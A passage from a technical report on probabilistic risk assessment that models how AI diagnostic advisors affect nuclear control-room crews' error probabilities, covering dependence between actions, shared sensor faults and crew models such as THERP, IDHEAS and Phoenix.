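| None | 0.0174 | 0.0174 | 0.0174 |
| Fault diagnosis only | 0.0140 | 0.0166 | 0.0292 |
| Computerised procedure only | 0.0139 | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |
| All aids | 0.0050 | 0.0095 | 0.0195 |

With every aid in place and a diagnosis system that is 99.9% reliable, failures fall by 71%, though part of that gain comes from the better indicators and a computerised procedure that lets the operator check off steps. If the diagnosis system is only 95% reliable, the operator does worse than with no aids at all. On its own, a diagnosis system that is right 99% of the time reduces failures by only about 5%. The computerised procedure alone does as well as a diagnosis system that is 99.9% reliable, and it cannot give a wrong diagnosis because it gives none.

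Lee and colleagues assumed the values that determine these results because the aids were still in development. They chose the three reliability levels and set q and r at 0.5 for a skilled operator and 0.3 for a novice. No operators took part, and the model represents one person rather than a control room crew. The table therefore shows how sensitive the results are to the aid's reliability under those assumptions, but it is weak evidence of what a real aid would achieve. Lee and colleagues called for follow-up experiments.

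### How often can the advisor be wrong?

The recovery probabilities give a simple way to work out h_r and h_w from unaided performance. Suppose the operator's own diagnosis is wrong with probability h_0. If the advice is right, the operator fails only by starting out wrong and not correcting the mistake:

h_r = h_0(1 − r)

If the advice is wrong, an operator who was already wrong fails, and one who was right fails by giving in:

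h_w = h_0 + (1 − h_0)(1 − q)

Putting both into the basic equation gives

HEP = h_0 − (1 − w)·h_0·r + w·(1 − h_0)·(1 − q)

The middle term is the gain from errors the advisor corrects, and the last is the loss from correct diagnoses it overturns. The advisor helps only if the gain is larger, which means

w < h_0·r / [(1 − h_0)(1 − q) + h_0·r]

When q and r are both 0.5, the right-hand side equals h_0, so to help, the advisor must be wrong less often than the operator it advises. If a crew misdiagnoses one accident in a hundred, an advisor that is 98% accurate then does harm.

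| Operator's response to advice | Highest acceptable w if h_0 = 0.01 | Highest acceptable w if h_0 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3, r = 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.045 |
| q = 0.5, r = 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| q = 0.5, r = 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.167 |
| q = 0.9, r = 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.357 |

The same advisor can help on a task that people often get wrong and do harm on one they usually get right. Good operators make few errors for an advisor to correct, and bad advice can overturn their many correct diagnoses, so their ability to resist bad advice (q) matters more than their willingness to accept good advice (r). At an h_0 of 0.01, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 nearly doubles the advisor's acceptable error rate, while raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by nearly five.

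If operators follow right and wrong advice equally often, r equals 1 − q and making the advisor more persuasive does not move the limit. It stays at h_0 whether operators follow 10% or 90% of the recommendations that contradict them. The limit improves only if operators are better than chance at telling when to follow advice they disagree with.

Lee and colleagues' published totals come from the larger network, so the formula does not reproduce them. By the formula, the limit on w would be about 0.0075, the probability that their unaided skilled operator misjudges the plant state. A straight line between their results at 99% and 95% reliability crosses the unaided figure at a w of about 0.013, so both methods put the limit near one error in a hundred. The limit differs by task. Yang, Demichela and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving process maintenance through human-robot collaboration*, simulated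 robot-assisted inspection of pressure vessels with the AI's miss rate as a separate parameter and found a threshold of 0.04.

The derivation of h_r and h_w starts from h_0, the error rate of an operator working alone, and assumes that the advice arrives after the operator has formed an opinion, an assumption Strigini and colleagues had given up. If the advisor's diagnosis appears on the screen before the crew has read the gauges, the crew has no earlier opinion to keep or correct. The conditional equation still holds, but the analyst can no longer calculate its terms from unaided performance.

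Studies in which people commit to an answer before seeing the advice can check q and r directly. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected seven such studies of clinicians and counted every combination of first judgement, AI output and final decision. From their counts, q ranges from 0.64 to 0.91 and r from 0.16 to 0.81. The clinicians resisted wrong advice more often than Lee and colleagues assumed for skilled operators, and in four of the seven studies they accepted fewer than 40% of the right corrections. But the AI in these studies was wrong in 17% to 30% of cases, which gave the clinicians reason to doubt it. Operators who had seen an advisor be right for years might accept its advice much more readily.

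### When the operator and the advisor read the same sensors

The formula for the limit on w assumes that the advisor is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the operator is. This is hard to believe in the scenario that Lee and colleagues chose, because the failed pressure sensors would also feed a real diagnosis system. Their model still keeps the system's reliability fixed at 95% or more.

Lee later helped measure the effect. In *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System*, Choi and Lee (2020) trained a neural network on simulated accidents, and it diagnosed all 453 test cases correctly when the sensors worked. When they made one sensor at a time drift or stick at zero, accuracy across the seven sensors tested fell to 82.7%. It was 93% with a faulty pressuriser pressure sensor and 60% with a faulty secondary radiation sensor, whose reading is the main clue that separates a tube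 rupture from other leaks. The test was strict, since the network had to rank the right diagnosis first throughout the period from 200 seconds after the start to the end of the 15-minute run. Even so, a w of 0.07 or 0.4 is far outside the range Lee and colleagues had assumed.

Choi and Lee recovered much of the lost accuracy. One of their methods detects the faulty sensor, discards its signal and reconstructs the value from the other sensors, which restored accuracy to 100%. However, they tested only single faults, and several sensors fail together in the 2008 scenario. Six years later, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, still list sensitivity to instrument faults and unpredictable behaviour in situations outside the training data among the barriers to using AI diagnosis in real plants.

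Besides raising w, a shared sensor failure makes the operator and the advisor wrong at the same time. Let J be the probability that both are wrong. Without assuming independence,

HEP = h_0 − (h_0 − J)·r + (w − J)·(1 − q)

When operator and advisor errors overlap more, the advisor can correct fewer operator errors, but it can also overturn fewer correct diagnoses. If q and r are both 0.5, these effects cancel for a given w and h_0. If operators are good at telling right advice from wrong, more overlap raises the HEP. For example, with h_0 and w both 0.01, q at 0.9 and r at 0.5, the HEP is about 0.006 if the errors are independent. If the advisor is wrong in half of the cases where the operator is, the HEP rises to 0.008, which halves the benefit of the advisor. The overlap also raises h_w from 0.11 to 0.55, although q has not changed, because many of the operators who receive wrong advice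 were already wrong.

The clinical counts let an analyst test whether the AI's errors are independent of the clinician's. In the largest study, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. The AI was wrong in 56% of the cases that the clinician had first got wrong, but in 18% of those the clinician had first got right. The clinicians' error rate fell from 23.1% to 19.8% with the AI. A calculation that used the measured h_0, w, q and r but assumed independence would have predicted 17.7%, overstating the benefit by more than half. In a smaller study of spinal X-rays, the AI was wrong about equally often in both groups (23% and 22%), so independence is sometimes a fair approximation. In the colorectal study, clinicians also ended up with the right answer in 18% of the cases where they and the AI were both wrong at first, an outcome that Lee and colleagues' tree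 rules out.

People and AI make some of the same errors even when they don't use the same instruments. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of three-person committees and those of a current AI model, compared with 0.60 between two AI models.

Shared evidence can also do harm when the operator doesn't realise that it is shared. Suppose the radiation monitor has failed, and a crew that sees a falling pressuriser level and no radiation alarm leans towards an ordinary leak. The advisor reads the same monitor and names the same leak. The crew takes this as confirmation, although the advisor has added no new evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this double-counting. In its formula, a person who is right 84% of the time and receives advice drawn entirely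 from evidence they already have, from an AI that is right 76% of the time, drops to 83% by treating the advice as independent. Someone who recognised the overlap would ignore the advice and stay at 84%. When a person fully trusts an AI and already knows more than half of its evidence, a more capable AI can make that person less accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), which uses an earlier version of the model, finds that when the overlap is high enough, the assisted person is never the best choice, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

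Kong and colleagues fitted the model to data from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with an AI's help, but these data do not show how common double-counting is. The participants gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and the overlap was too small to show how far they noticed it. The study did not test whether a crew in an emergency would count the same gauge twice.

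An analyst can avoid the independence assumption by counting how often operators change their minds. Campagner and colleagues prove a general condition which, in this case, means that the advisor improves on the operator alone if more decisions change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. By that test, the clinicians did better with the AI than alone in all seven studies, but they also outperformed the AI in only three.

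### Missing, late and partly right advice

Two branches do not cover everything an advisor can do. It may give no answer, answer after the crew has committed itself, or get part of the answer right. The equation extends to any number of states: multiply the probability of each state by the HEP in that state, and add up the products. Here is an invented example for isolating the ruptured generator:

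| State of the advice | Probability | HEP in that state | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and in time | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.00475 |
| Names the wrong accident | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.00250 |
| Names a rupture in the wrong generator | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.00150 |
| Missing | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.00036 |
| Right but late | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00020 |
| **Total** | 1 | | **0.0093** |

Missing advice needs its own HEP rather than h_0, the value for a crew working alone, because a crew that normally has an advisor may have lost practice or may read the advisor's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld some of its predictions. Withholding reduced the harm from over-reliance overall but increased false negatives.

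Whether advice comes too late depends on the accident. In Choi and Lee's system, detecting a faulty sensor took 140 seconds on average, and reconstructing its signal took about nine more. That is a small part of the 40 minutes that crews had in the harder simulator scenario. The delay matters more if the crew has already settled on an explanation. Correct advice then contradicts that explanation, and the value of the advice depends on r, the chance that the crew changes its mind.

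Partly right advice is the hardest to classify. Cho and Lee's proposed interface shows a leading diagnosis and, when the operator asks, other candidates with confidence levels, the supporting evidence, and a check on whether the instruments are sound. If the true accident is second on the list with 40% confidence, the advice is strictly wrong, but it includes the right answer. The HEP then probably lies between h_r and h_w, and depends on whether a crew under time pressure opens the list. Dividing advice into more states describes the advisor better but takes more data. The two-state equation needs three numbers and the five-state table needs nine, most of them for situations that seldom occur.

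## What does a single averaged factor hide?

An analyst who has estimated w, h_r and h_w can still combine them into one average HEP and enter the result as a PSF multiplier. This loses nothing for a single action, but it can misstate the combined probability of failure when two actions rely on the same advice. An invented example shows by how much.

### One action, then two

Suppose a crew with no advisor fails an action once in 100 attempts (h_0 = 0.01). The advisor is wrong in one accident out of 100 (w = 0.01). The crew fails once in 1,000 attempts when the advice is right (h_r = 0.001) and three times in ten when it is wrong (h_w = 0.3). The average is

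HEP = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00399

A PSF multiplier of 0.4 on the unaided HEP reproduces this almost to the last digit.

Now suppose the crew has to take two actions in a tube rupture, diagnosing the rupture early and isolating the damaged generator later. Suppose also that the procedures would let a crew that missed the diagnosis still isolate the right generator, so the accident gets worse only if both actions fail. Both actions have the values above. If the advisor names the wrong accident, its answer stays on the screen during both actions, and nothing else links them.

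Multiplying the averages gives 0.00399² ≈ 1.6 in 100,000. Keeping the advice as an event gives

P(both fail) = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.3² ≈ 9.0 in 10,000

which is about 57 times higher. Multiplying the averages treats each action as if it received fresh advice, so a crew that the advisor misled the first time would almost certainly get good advice the second time. But a failed first action is strong evidence that the advice is wrong. Of the 0.00399 probability of failure, 0.003 comes from wrong advice, so after one failure there is a 75% chance that the advisor is wrong. The probability of failing the second action is then 0.23, not 0.004.

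The choice of model can change whether the advisor appears to help or harm. If an unaided crew's two failures are independent, the crew fails both actions one time in 10,000. Multiplying the averages suggests that the advisor makes this double failure about six times rarer, but in the event model it becomes nine times more common.

### Adding dependence afterwards

A practising analyst would fairly object to multiplying those two HEPs without adjusting for dependence. Hamza (2024), in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, notes that NRC guidance on good practice asks analysts to assume high dependence between human failures in the same sequence when they first screen a model. The usual formulas, which come from THERP and are reused in SPAR-H, raise the HEP of the second action, k, according to one of five levels of dependence. The examples of each level are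 Hamza's, and the table's last two columns apply the formulas to the two actions above.

| Level | HEP of the second action after the first fails | Example | Value if k = 0.00399 | Both fail, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | Routine scans of displays, well apart in time | 0.004 | 0.16 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | Colleagues new to each other, with little mutual confidence | 0.054 | 2.1 |
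| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | A supervisor and operators working together in normal conditions | 0.146 | 5.8 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | An operator checking a supervisor's work | 0.502 | 20 |
| Complete | 1 | A skipped step that later steps rely on | 1 | 40 |
| *Advice kept as an event* | | | *0.226* | *9.0* |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that the five formulas are really one:

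P(second fails | first fails) = d + (1 − d)·k

The degree of dependence, d, is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1, depending on the level. For the advisor in the example, d should be about 0.22, which is between moderate (1/7) and high (1/2). Choosing moderate understates the joint probability by about a third, and choosing high overstates it by a factor of 2.2. Either error would be tolerable in a risk model, and both are far smaller than a factor of 57.

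It is hard to know which level to choose. The three advisors below all have an h_r of 0.001 and an average HEP of 0.00399, and therefore the same multiplier of 0.4.

| Advisor | w | h_w | HEP of the second action after the first fails | Both fail, per 10,000 | THERP level it falls between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often wrong, usually overruled | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.96 | Zero and low |
| The original example | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 9.0 | Moderate and high |
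| Rarely wrong, nearly always followed | 0.003 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 30 | High and complete |

The joint probabilities differ by a factor of 31, and the analyst can't tell from the averaged HEP which advisor is in the control room. To pick the right level, the analyst has to know how often the advisor is wrong and what crews do when it is, which is enough to build the separate-event model directly.

Assigning high dependence to every pair would avoid the problem, but all three advisors would then get the same 20 in 10,000, which is 21 times too high for the first and a third too low for the last. This may be good enough for a plant that only has to show that its risk is acceptable, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer an advisor whose mistakes crews can catch.

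The levels rest on judgement. Yang and Park report that THERP gave no documented basis for its values of d and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park's own first estimates come from student operators starting up a simulated reactor, and range from 0.2 to 1 across the eight pairs of actions listed. But each estimate depends on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. No pair had more than about five trials in which the first action failed, so a single trial in which both failed was enough to put d at roughly 0.2, and the low level could not have appeared in the list. Dependence was higher when both actions used the same area of the interface, which might matter for an advisor, though the regression behind this finding explains only about a third of the variation.

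THERP also has a rule for when dependence ends. As Hamza explains, a failure puts the operator into an error-likely state that lasts until the operator performs a task correctly. That seems reasonable for a confused operator, but a correct step by the crew does not remove the advisor's wrong answer. If the example had a third action with the same values, and the crew failed the first and succeeded at the second, the probability of failing the third would still be 0.20. Resetting the dependence to zero after the success would give 0.004, about 50 times too low.

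Crews without an advisor also fail to correct their errors, so this doesn't mean the advisor is a bad idea. The next table includes the same ordinary crew dependence in both cases, in addition to any dependence the shared advice causes.

| Crew's own dependence | Both fail without the advisor, per 10,000 | Both fail with the advisor, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Low | 6.0 | 10.6 |
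| Moderate | 15.1 | 13.4 |
| High | 50.5 | 24.5 |

When an unaided crew's errors depend little on one another, the crew does better without this advisor. Above roughly moderate dependence, it does better with the advisor, because correct advice prevents many first errors that would have led to more. An analyst who compares the aided crew with an unaided crew whose errors are independent will therefore judge the advisor too harshly.

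### Other things that disappear into the average

A PRA calculates total risk and ranks events by how much they contribute to it. Plants use the ranking to decide what to test, maintain and train for. One common measure is the share of the risk that would disappear if an event never happened. In the two-action example, wrong advice accounts for 99.9% of the double failures, but the two human failures rank highest in the averaged model, so more operator training looks like the obvious remedy. But general training that halved h_r would lower the joint probability by less than 0.1%. Halving w would nearly halve it, and training crews to resist wrong advice well enough to halve h_w would cut it to about a quarter.

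Averaging may also remove the accident sequence before it is ranked. Risk software lists cutsets, the combinations of failures that are just sufficient to cause the outcome, and drops those below a chosen frequency. Suppose the double failure matters only when a tube rupture (0.003 a year) coincides with a hardware fault that has a probability of one in 10,000. Multiplying the averages gives the combination a frequency of about 5 × 10⁻¹² a year, so a cut-off of 10⁻¹¹ removes it. Modelling the advice as an event gives 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the combination stays. *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process* (Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues, 2014) treats accounting for dependence before applying the cut-off as a fundamental step, because otherwise the software can discard combinations that matter.

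**Shared sensor faults.** A risk model may already include the failure of a radiation monitor as a hardware event. An analyst who models the advice separately can link that failure to wrong advice, which a PSF multiplier doesn't allow. Suppose the monitor has failed in 0.5% of ruptures. When it has failed, the advisor is wrong 40% of the time, the error rate Choi and Lee measured for that sensor in a strict test. Otherwise, the advisor is wrong 0.8% of the time, so w is still 0.01 overall. Suppose also that h_w rises to 0.8 and h_r to 0.01 when the monitor has failed, because the crew has lost the same reading. The average HEP rises only from 0.0040 to 0.0050, but the probability of failing both actions more than doubles, to 20 in 10,000. Nearly two-thirds of that probability comes from the 0.5% of ruptures with a failed monitor.

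If a second operator checks the first and misses one error in ten, the HEP for a single action falls from 0.00399 to 0.0004. But both operators see the same advisor. If the second operator misses six in ten of the errors made when the advice is wrong, the HEP is 0.0019, so the check roughly halves the failures instead of cutting them tenfold. The second operator still catches nine in ten of the ordinary slips, but these were a minority of the failures. The shared advisor can link the two operators' errors even if neither influences the other.

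**The same model at many plants.** Fifty plants that each have 0.003 tube ruptures a year will together have one about every seven years. Suppose they all run the same advisor, and its probability of giving wrong advice, w, is 0.01. If its errors are scattered at random, one rupture in 100 gets wrong advice. But w could instead be a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that makes it misdiagnose every tube rupture. Each plant has the same average HEP in both cases. In the second case, though, the two-action arithmetic applies to plants. If a crew at one plant fails with this advisor and nobody fixes the flaw, the probability that a crew at another plant fails in the next rupture is 0.23. A plant-by-plant PRA with an averaged factor misses this dependence between plants, but the separate-event model can include it if the analyst uses the same event for every plant.

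Hamza finds limited work on dependence between human failures at multi-unit plants, and almost none for sites where one crew runs several small reactors. One developer, NuScale Power, has sought approval for three operators to run up to twelve reactors from a single control room. An earthquake there could require a single AI advisor to diagnose all twelve at once.

### Can current dependence methods carry an advisor?

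THERP's dependence levels describe how closely two actions are connected, but not what connects them. Newer methods are meant to identify the cause, so they should be better suited to modeling an advisor.

The NRC's companion to IDHEAS-ECA for dependence comes from Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*. It drops the five levels. The analyst first asks whether two human failure events share any of five things: functions or systems, closeness in time, personnel, location, and procedure. For each that applies, the analyst looks for ways in which the first failure makes the second action harder, such as a wrong picture of the accident or less time. Every effect that the analyst cannot rule out has an impact value, P_d, and the screening formula combines them:

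Dependent HEP = 1 − (1 − P₂) × (1 − P_d1) × (1 − P_d2) × …

P₂ is the HEP of the second action on its own. If the same crew carries a wrong understanding from one action to the next, the guidance sets P_d to 0.3. In the example, this gives 0.303 for the second action and about 12 in 10,000 for both, close to the true value of 9.0 in 10,000. The agreement is largely coincidental, because 0.3 is also the h_w chosen for the example. For the nearly-always-followed advisor, the same entry would be 2.5 times too low.

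It's also doubtful that the guidance allows the entry. Kichline and colleagues warn analysts not to count conditions that would have existed without the first failure. Wrong advice is on the screen whether or not the crew acts on it, so on a strict reading it creates no dependence. But in a later paper, *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2022) define cognitive dependence to include cases where the reason for the first failure is also expected to affect the second action. That describes a misleading advisor well, so careful analysts could cite the method for either conclusion.

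IDHEAS-DEP explicitly recognises one common cause, a faulty procedure. If both actions use the procedure, the first failure is likely to result from the fault, and the crew has no chance to recover in between, IDHEAS-DEP sets the second HEP to 1. An analyst could treat the advisor as a procedure, but the joint probability would then be 40 in 10,000, which assumes that every crew that fails the first action also fails the second.

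The grounds for ruling out dependence also need care because they include extra people and diverse cues, similar to the NRC handbook's list of things that break a wrong mindset. If the extra person is the shift technical advisor (a human engineer) and relies on the AI advisor's diagnosis, or if the analyst counts the AI advisor as one of the diverse cues, the method would rule out dependence that the AI advisor created. The guidance may still change, because the NRC's *Research Information Letter Report* (2025) invited public comments on it until January 26, 2026.

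The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power industry funds, has a method that comes closer to what modeling an advisor requires. In *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) look for a believable mechanism that could cause a whole group of operator actions to fail, and model it as a separate event. In the fault tree, an OR gate joins this event to each action in the group, just as analysts model a common cause that disables several pumps. "The crew follows a wrong diagnosis from the advisor" could be modeled this way. In the example, the shared event would have a probability of w × h_w², or 9.0 in 10,000, and each action would keep the rest of its HEP. Together these give about 9.1 in 10,000, within about 1% of the right answer.

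The shared event is easier to identify than to quantify. One option in the method is to take the lowest probability of a thinking error among the actions in the group. If those probabilities are already averages that include the advisor, the result is 0.00399, more than four times too high. The other option is to analyse the shared event with the same HRA method as the individual actions. Thornsbury and colleagues work through seven actions that protect the seals of the reactor coolant pumps, and they exclude misleading information as a cause because the instruments are numerous and diverse. If an advisor condensed those instruments' readings into one diagnosis, analysts would have to reconsider that exclusion, at least for crews that read the diagnosis first.

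When no other credible cause remains, Thornsbury and colleagues use a default probability that the crew pursues the wrong goal: 5 in 10,000 when less than an hour is available and 5 in 100,000 when there is more. The tenfold reduction gives credit for the emergency team and extra staff who arrive in a longer accident. That credit assumes newcomers bring a fresh view, so analysts should be cautious about giving it when the advisor briefs them. The example's 9.0 in 10,000 exceeds both defaults, so neither would cover this advisor. A 2026 peer review found no fundamental flaw in the method but asked for more documentation of how analysts identify the shared events.

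Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, offer the most exact fit. Their network can link two human failures to a shared cause, and they list "the same indication source" and "the same interface feature" among the possibilities. The failures don't have to influence each other. Seeing the first one changes the estimate of the cause, and the new estimate changes the probability of the second. Let the shared cause be the state of the advice:

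1. Before any failure, the probability that the advice is wrong is 0.01.
2. After the first failure it is 0.01 × 0.3 / 0.00399 ≈ 0.75.
3. The second HEP is therefore 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.001 ≈ 0.23.

This is the true value because the calculation is the separate-event model in another notation. The network can also include the first failure's effects on the crew, such as higher stress, which Cheng and colleagues treat as a different kind of dependence. An analyst could also add a failed sensor as a cause of the wrong advice. Because the state of the advice remains in the network, a correct step lowers the probability that the advisor is wrong but not to zero, so the network gives the correct value of 0.20 for the third action.

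Cheng and colleagues built the method into Phoenix, the framework that Jafarli and Al-Douri applied to the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and say it can work on top of other HRA methods. Their only worked case so far has a crew open relief valves by hand after a loss of all AC power. The crew completes the first step, and this success slightly lowers the estimated chance of stress and poor teamwork in the next one. The case includes no misleading source of information and no failed first step. To use the network for an advisor, an analyst would still have to supply w, h_r and h_w.

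## Can the advisor be modelled as a member of the crew?

Cheng and colleagues' network still needs a value for h_w, the HEP after wrong advice, and that one number covers several steps. To avoid the error, someone has to read the message, doubt it, voice the doubt and persuade the supervisor. HRA already has models of how control-room crews handle messages from one another. An analyst who adds the advisor to one of these models can estimate h_w from the separate steps, and perhaps find data for some of them.

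### One person checking another

THERP has the simplest crew model. One person does a task, another checks it, and an error stands only if the checker misses it. The analyst picks one of THERP's five levels of dependence for the pair, such as high dependence when an operator checks a supervisor's work.

To model an advisor as a crew member, the analyst has to decide what it checks and how much its errors depend on the crew's. The dependence levels are awkward to apply because they mostly describe relationships between people. An advisor is under no pressure to please a supervisor, which suggests zero dependence, but it reads the same sensors as the crew, which suggests high dependence. If the crew and the advisor each misdiagnose 1 accident in 100, both are wrong in 1 accident in 10,000 at zero dependence and in about 50 in 10,000 at high dependence.

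Even with the right level, the checker model leaves out the harm an advisor can do, because in it a check never makes anything worse. Suppose the advisor is wrong 1% of the time and the crew gives up a correct diagnosis in half the cases where wrong advice contradicts it. This adds about 50 failures in 10,000, which the model omits. The model suits an advisor that waits until the crew has decided before prompting a second look, but not one that puts a generator's name on the screen first.

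### A simulated crew

IDAC (information, decision and action in a crew context) models how each operator takes in information, decides what it means and acts on it. Chang and Mosleh (2007), in *Cognitive modeling and dynamic probabilistic simulation of operating crew response*, developed it to predict a nuclear crew's responses for use in a PRA. The original model has three roles: a decision-maker (the shift supervisor), an action-taker and a consultant. The consultant role seems the natural one for an AI advisor.

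That slot is empty in the simulation that Coyne (2009), in *A Predictive Model of Nuclear Power Plant Crew Decision-Making and Performance*, built on IDAC. Its crew has only a decision-maker and an action-taker. A physics model of a pressurised water reactor drives a simulated control panel with more than 180 indicators and 70 alarms, and the operators know only what they have read from it. The simulation branches wherever a crew might skip a procedure step, work more slowly or settle on a different diagnosis. For each operator, the analyst has to supply:

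- rules for diagnosing plant events
- a map of the controls, indicators and alarms
- memorised responses to familiar situations
- tendencies, such as how readily the operator skips steps
- the timing of actions and communication

An advisor would not need an invented profile like this. It is software, so an analyst could connect the real program to the simulated panel and record its diagnoses as the accident develops, including those it makes when a simulated sensor fails. No simulation can do this with a human consultant. The model still lacks rules for when the simulated supervisor reads the advisor's message and what the supervisor does about it. Coyne calibrated the simulated operators against real crews in the Halden simulator who had no such advisor.

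*Dynamic Behavior of Operating Crew in Complex Systems* (Azarkhil, 2013), which extends IDAC to teams, gives the most detailed list of ways a message can fail. A message may never arrive, or it may arrive corrupted, late or at the wrong person. The receiver may overlook, misinterpret, discount or dismiss it. Azarkhil links these failures to influences such as stress, information load, trust within the team and how easy the communication device is to use. Most of this applies to an advisor's messages with little change.

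Deference is harder to transfer from human crews to an advisor. Azarkhil adopts a scheme from Sasou and Reason, who studied accidents in the nuclear, aviation and shipping industries. In this scheme, a team fails to correct an error because nobody detects it, because somebody detects it but doesn't speak up, or because somebody speaks up and the team still doesn't fix it. Sasou and Reason blamed steep differences in authority and excessive professional courtesy, among other causes. An advisor has no formal authority, but a junior operator may still hesitate to contradict a system that the supervisor trusts.

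The three points also divide q, the probability that a correct diagnosis survives wrong advice, into steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that somebody notices the wrong advice 80% of the time, speaks up in 70% of those cases, and persuades the others in 90% of those. The crew then resists wrong advice with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50, which is also the value Lee and colleagues assumed for a skilled operator. Training that raised speaking up from 70% to 95% would raise q to 0.68 and cut the cases where wrong advice prevails by about a third. An analyst with only a single value for q cannot see which step to work on. No existing database supplies the probabilities of these steps for an AI advisor.

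### The tube rupture in a crew response tree

Phoenix, the method that Jafarli and Al-Douri applied to Flight 302, combines three layers. A crew response tree shows the crew's opportunities to perform a safety function. Fault trees show how the crew could fail at each branch, and a Bayesian network links those failures to the working conditions. In *Phoenix*, Ekanem and Mosleh give analysts a flowchart of questions for drawing the tree. The questions are whether the function starts automatically, whether a procedure leads the crew to it, and whether there are other entry points or other equipment that would do the same job.

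Isolating a steam generator is their own example of a function that does not start automatically, so everything depends on the crew. Take the variant in which the radiation indications have failed, and suppose that the advisor reads the same dead monitors and names an ordinary leak inside the containment. An illustrative tree has these branches:

1. The radiation alarm should send the crew to the tube-rupture procedure. It never sounds.
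2. The water level rises in one generator, which gives the crew another way into the procedure.
3. If the crew misses that cue, a later step has them compare the generators.
4. Once in the right procedure, the crew identifies the ruptured generator and closes its valves.

The advisor's message has to come before all of these branches and stay the same along each path. Suppose a crew with no advice misses the second branch with probability 0.1 and then the third with probability 0.2, so it never reaches the procedure 2% of the time. If wrong advice raises the two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, the crew never reaches the procedure 24% of the time. An analyst who adjusted only the second branch, where the advice first appears, would get 8%.

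At each branch, the fault tree divides crew failures into failures to collect the information, to decide correctly or to act correctly. Each path ends in one of 19 crew failure modes, which Ekanem and Mosleh define as mutually exclusive to avoid counting a failure twice. Several of these modes describe effects that an advisor's message can have on a crew.

| What happens | Crew failure mode |
|---|---|
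| The crew sees the advisor's diagnosis and stops checking the generator levels | Decision to stop gathering data |
| An operator sees the level rising but explains it away because the advisor named a leak | Data discounted |
| The crew weighs all the evidence and still accepts the leak | Plant state misdiagnosed |
| The advisor correctly names generator A, and the crew dismisses the message | Data discounted |
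| The advisor correctly names generator A, and an operator reads out "B" to the supervisor | Information miscommunicated |
| The advisor wrongly names generator B, and the crew isolates B | Plant state misdiagnosed |

The last row is easy to get wrong because Phoenix also has a failure mode for acting on the wrong component. That mode fits an operator who means to close the valve on A but closes the one on B, whereas a crew that follows bad advice does what it intended.

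These modes describe only the crew's errors, so to model the advisor as a crew member, the analyst has to give it a fault tree too. The advisor could fail to obtain data, misdiagnose the plant or deliver its message late. The names of some Phoenix modes also fit the advisor's errors, but the probabilities can't be reused. Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, estimated probabilities for the crew failure modes from training-simulator records, expert knowledge and psychological research, and compared some of the results with operating experience at German plants. This evidence can help with the rows in the table, but because it is all about people, the probability of wrong advice has to come from tests of the advisor.

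### The teamwork function in IDHEAS

IDHEAS-G, the NRC's general framework, describes human tasks through five mental functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action and interteam coordination. The NRC reserves the last for coordination between separate teams, such as the control room, field operators and the technical support centre that opens during an emergency. Work within a control-room crew belongs to the other four functions, so an advisor modelled as a member of that crew would fall under those four.

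How the advisor is modelled therefore depends on who receives its messages, and the same software could need two different models at one plant. If it runs on a control-room screen, its errors affect the crew's understanding and decisions. If it runs in the technical support centre and the staff there pass its diagnosis on, the interteam function applies as well, and the analyst has to consider whether the message gets through and whether both teams understand the accident in the same way.

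IDHEAS-G breaks a crew's decision-making into steps, which helps to define the advisor's tasks. An advisor could supply data or evaluate a plan, but it could not authorise the decision, which the shift supervisor normally does. The framework also lists mechanisms that can lead to poor decisions, including a bias towards the first judgement people encounter and a close group's desire for agreement. An advisor that answers before the crew has looked at the gauges supplies that first judgement. IDHEAS-G describes this problem well but gives no error rate for it, so the analyst still has to find one.

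### How far is an advisor like a colleague?

Crew models work for human colleagues because analysts can take certain things about them for granted.

Two operators are only partly independent observers, because they watch many of the same instruments. But an operator who has doubts can walk to another panel or send someone into the plant to look. Most AI advisors cannot do this because their inputs are fixed.

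An advisor built on a language model can also accept typed input from the crew, which gives it more information but may make it less independent. For example, a crew that describes the event as a leak has already given the advisor a diagnosis. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* that small changes in the wording of an instruction can greatly change what such a system does.

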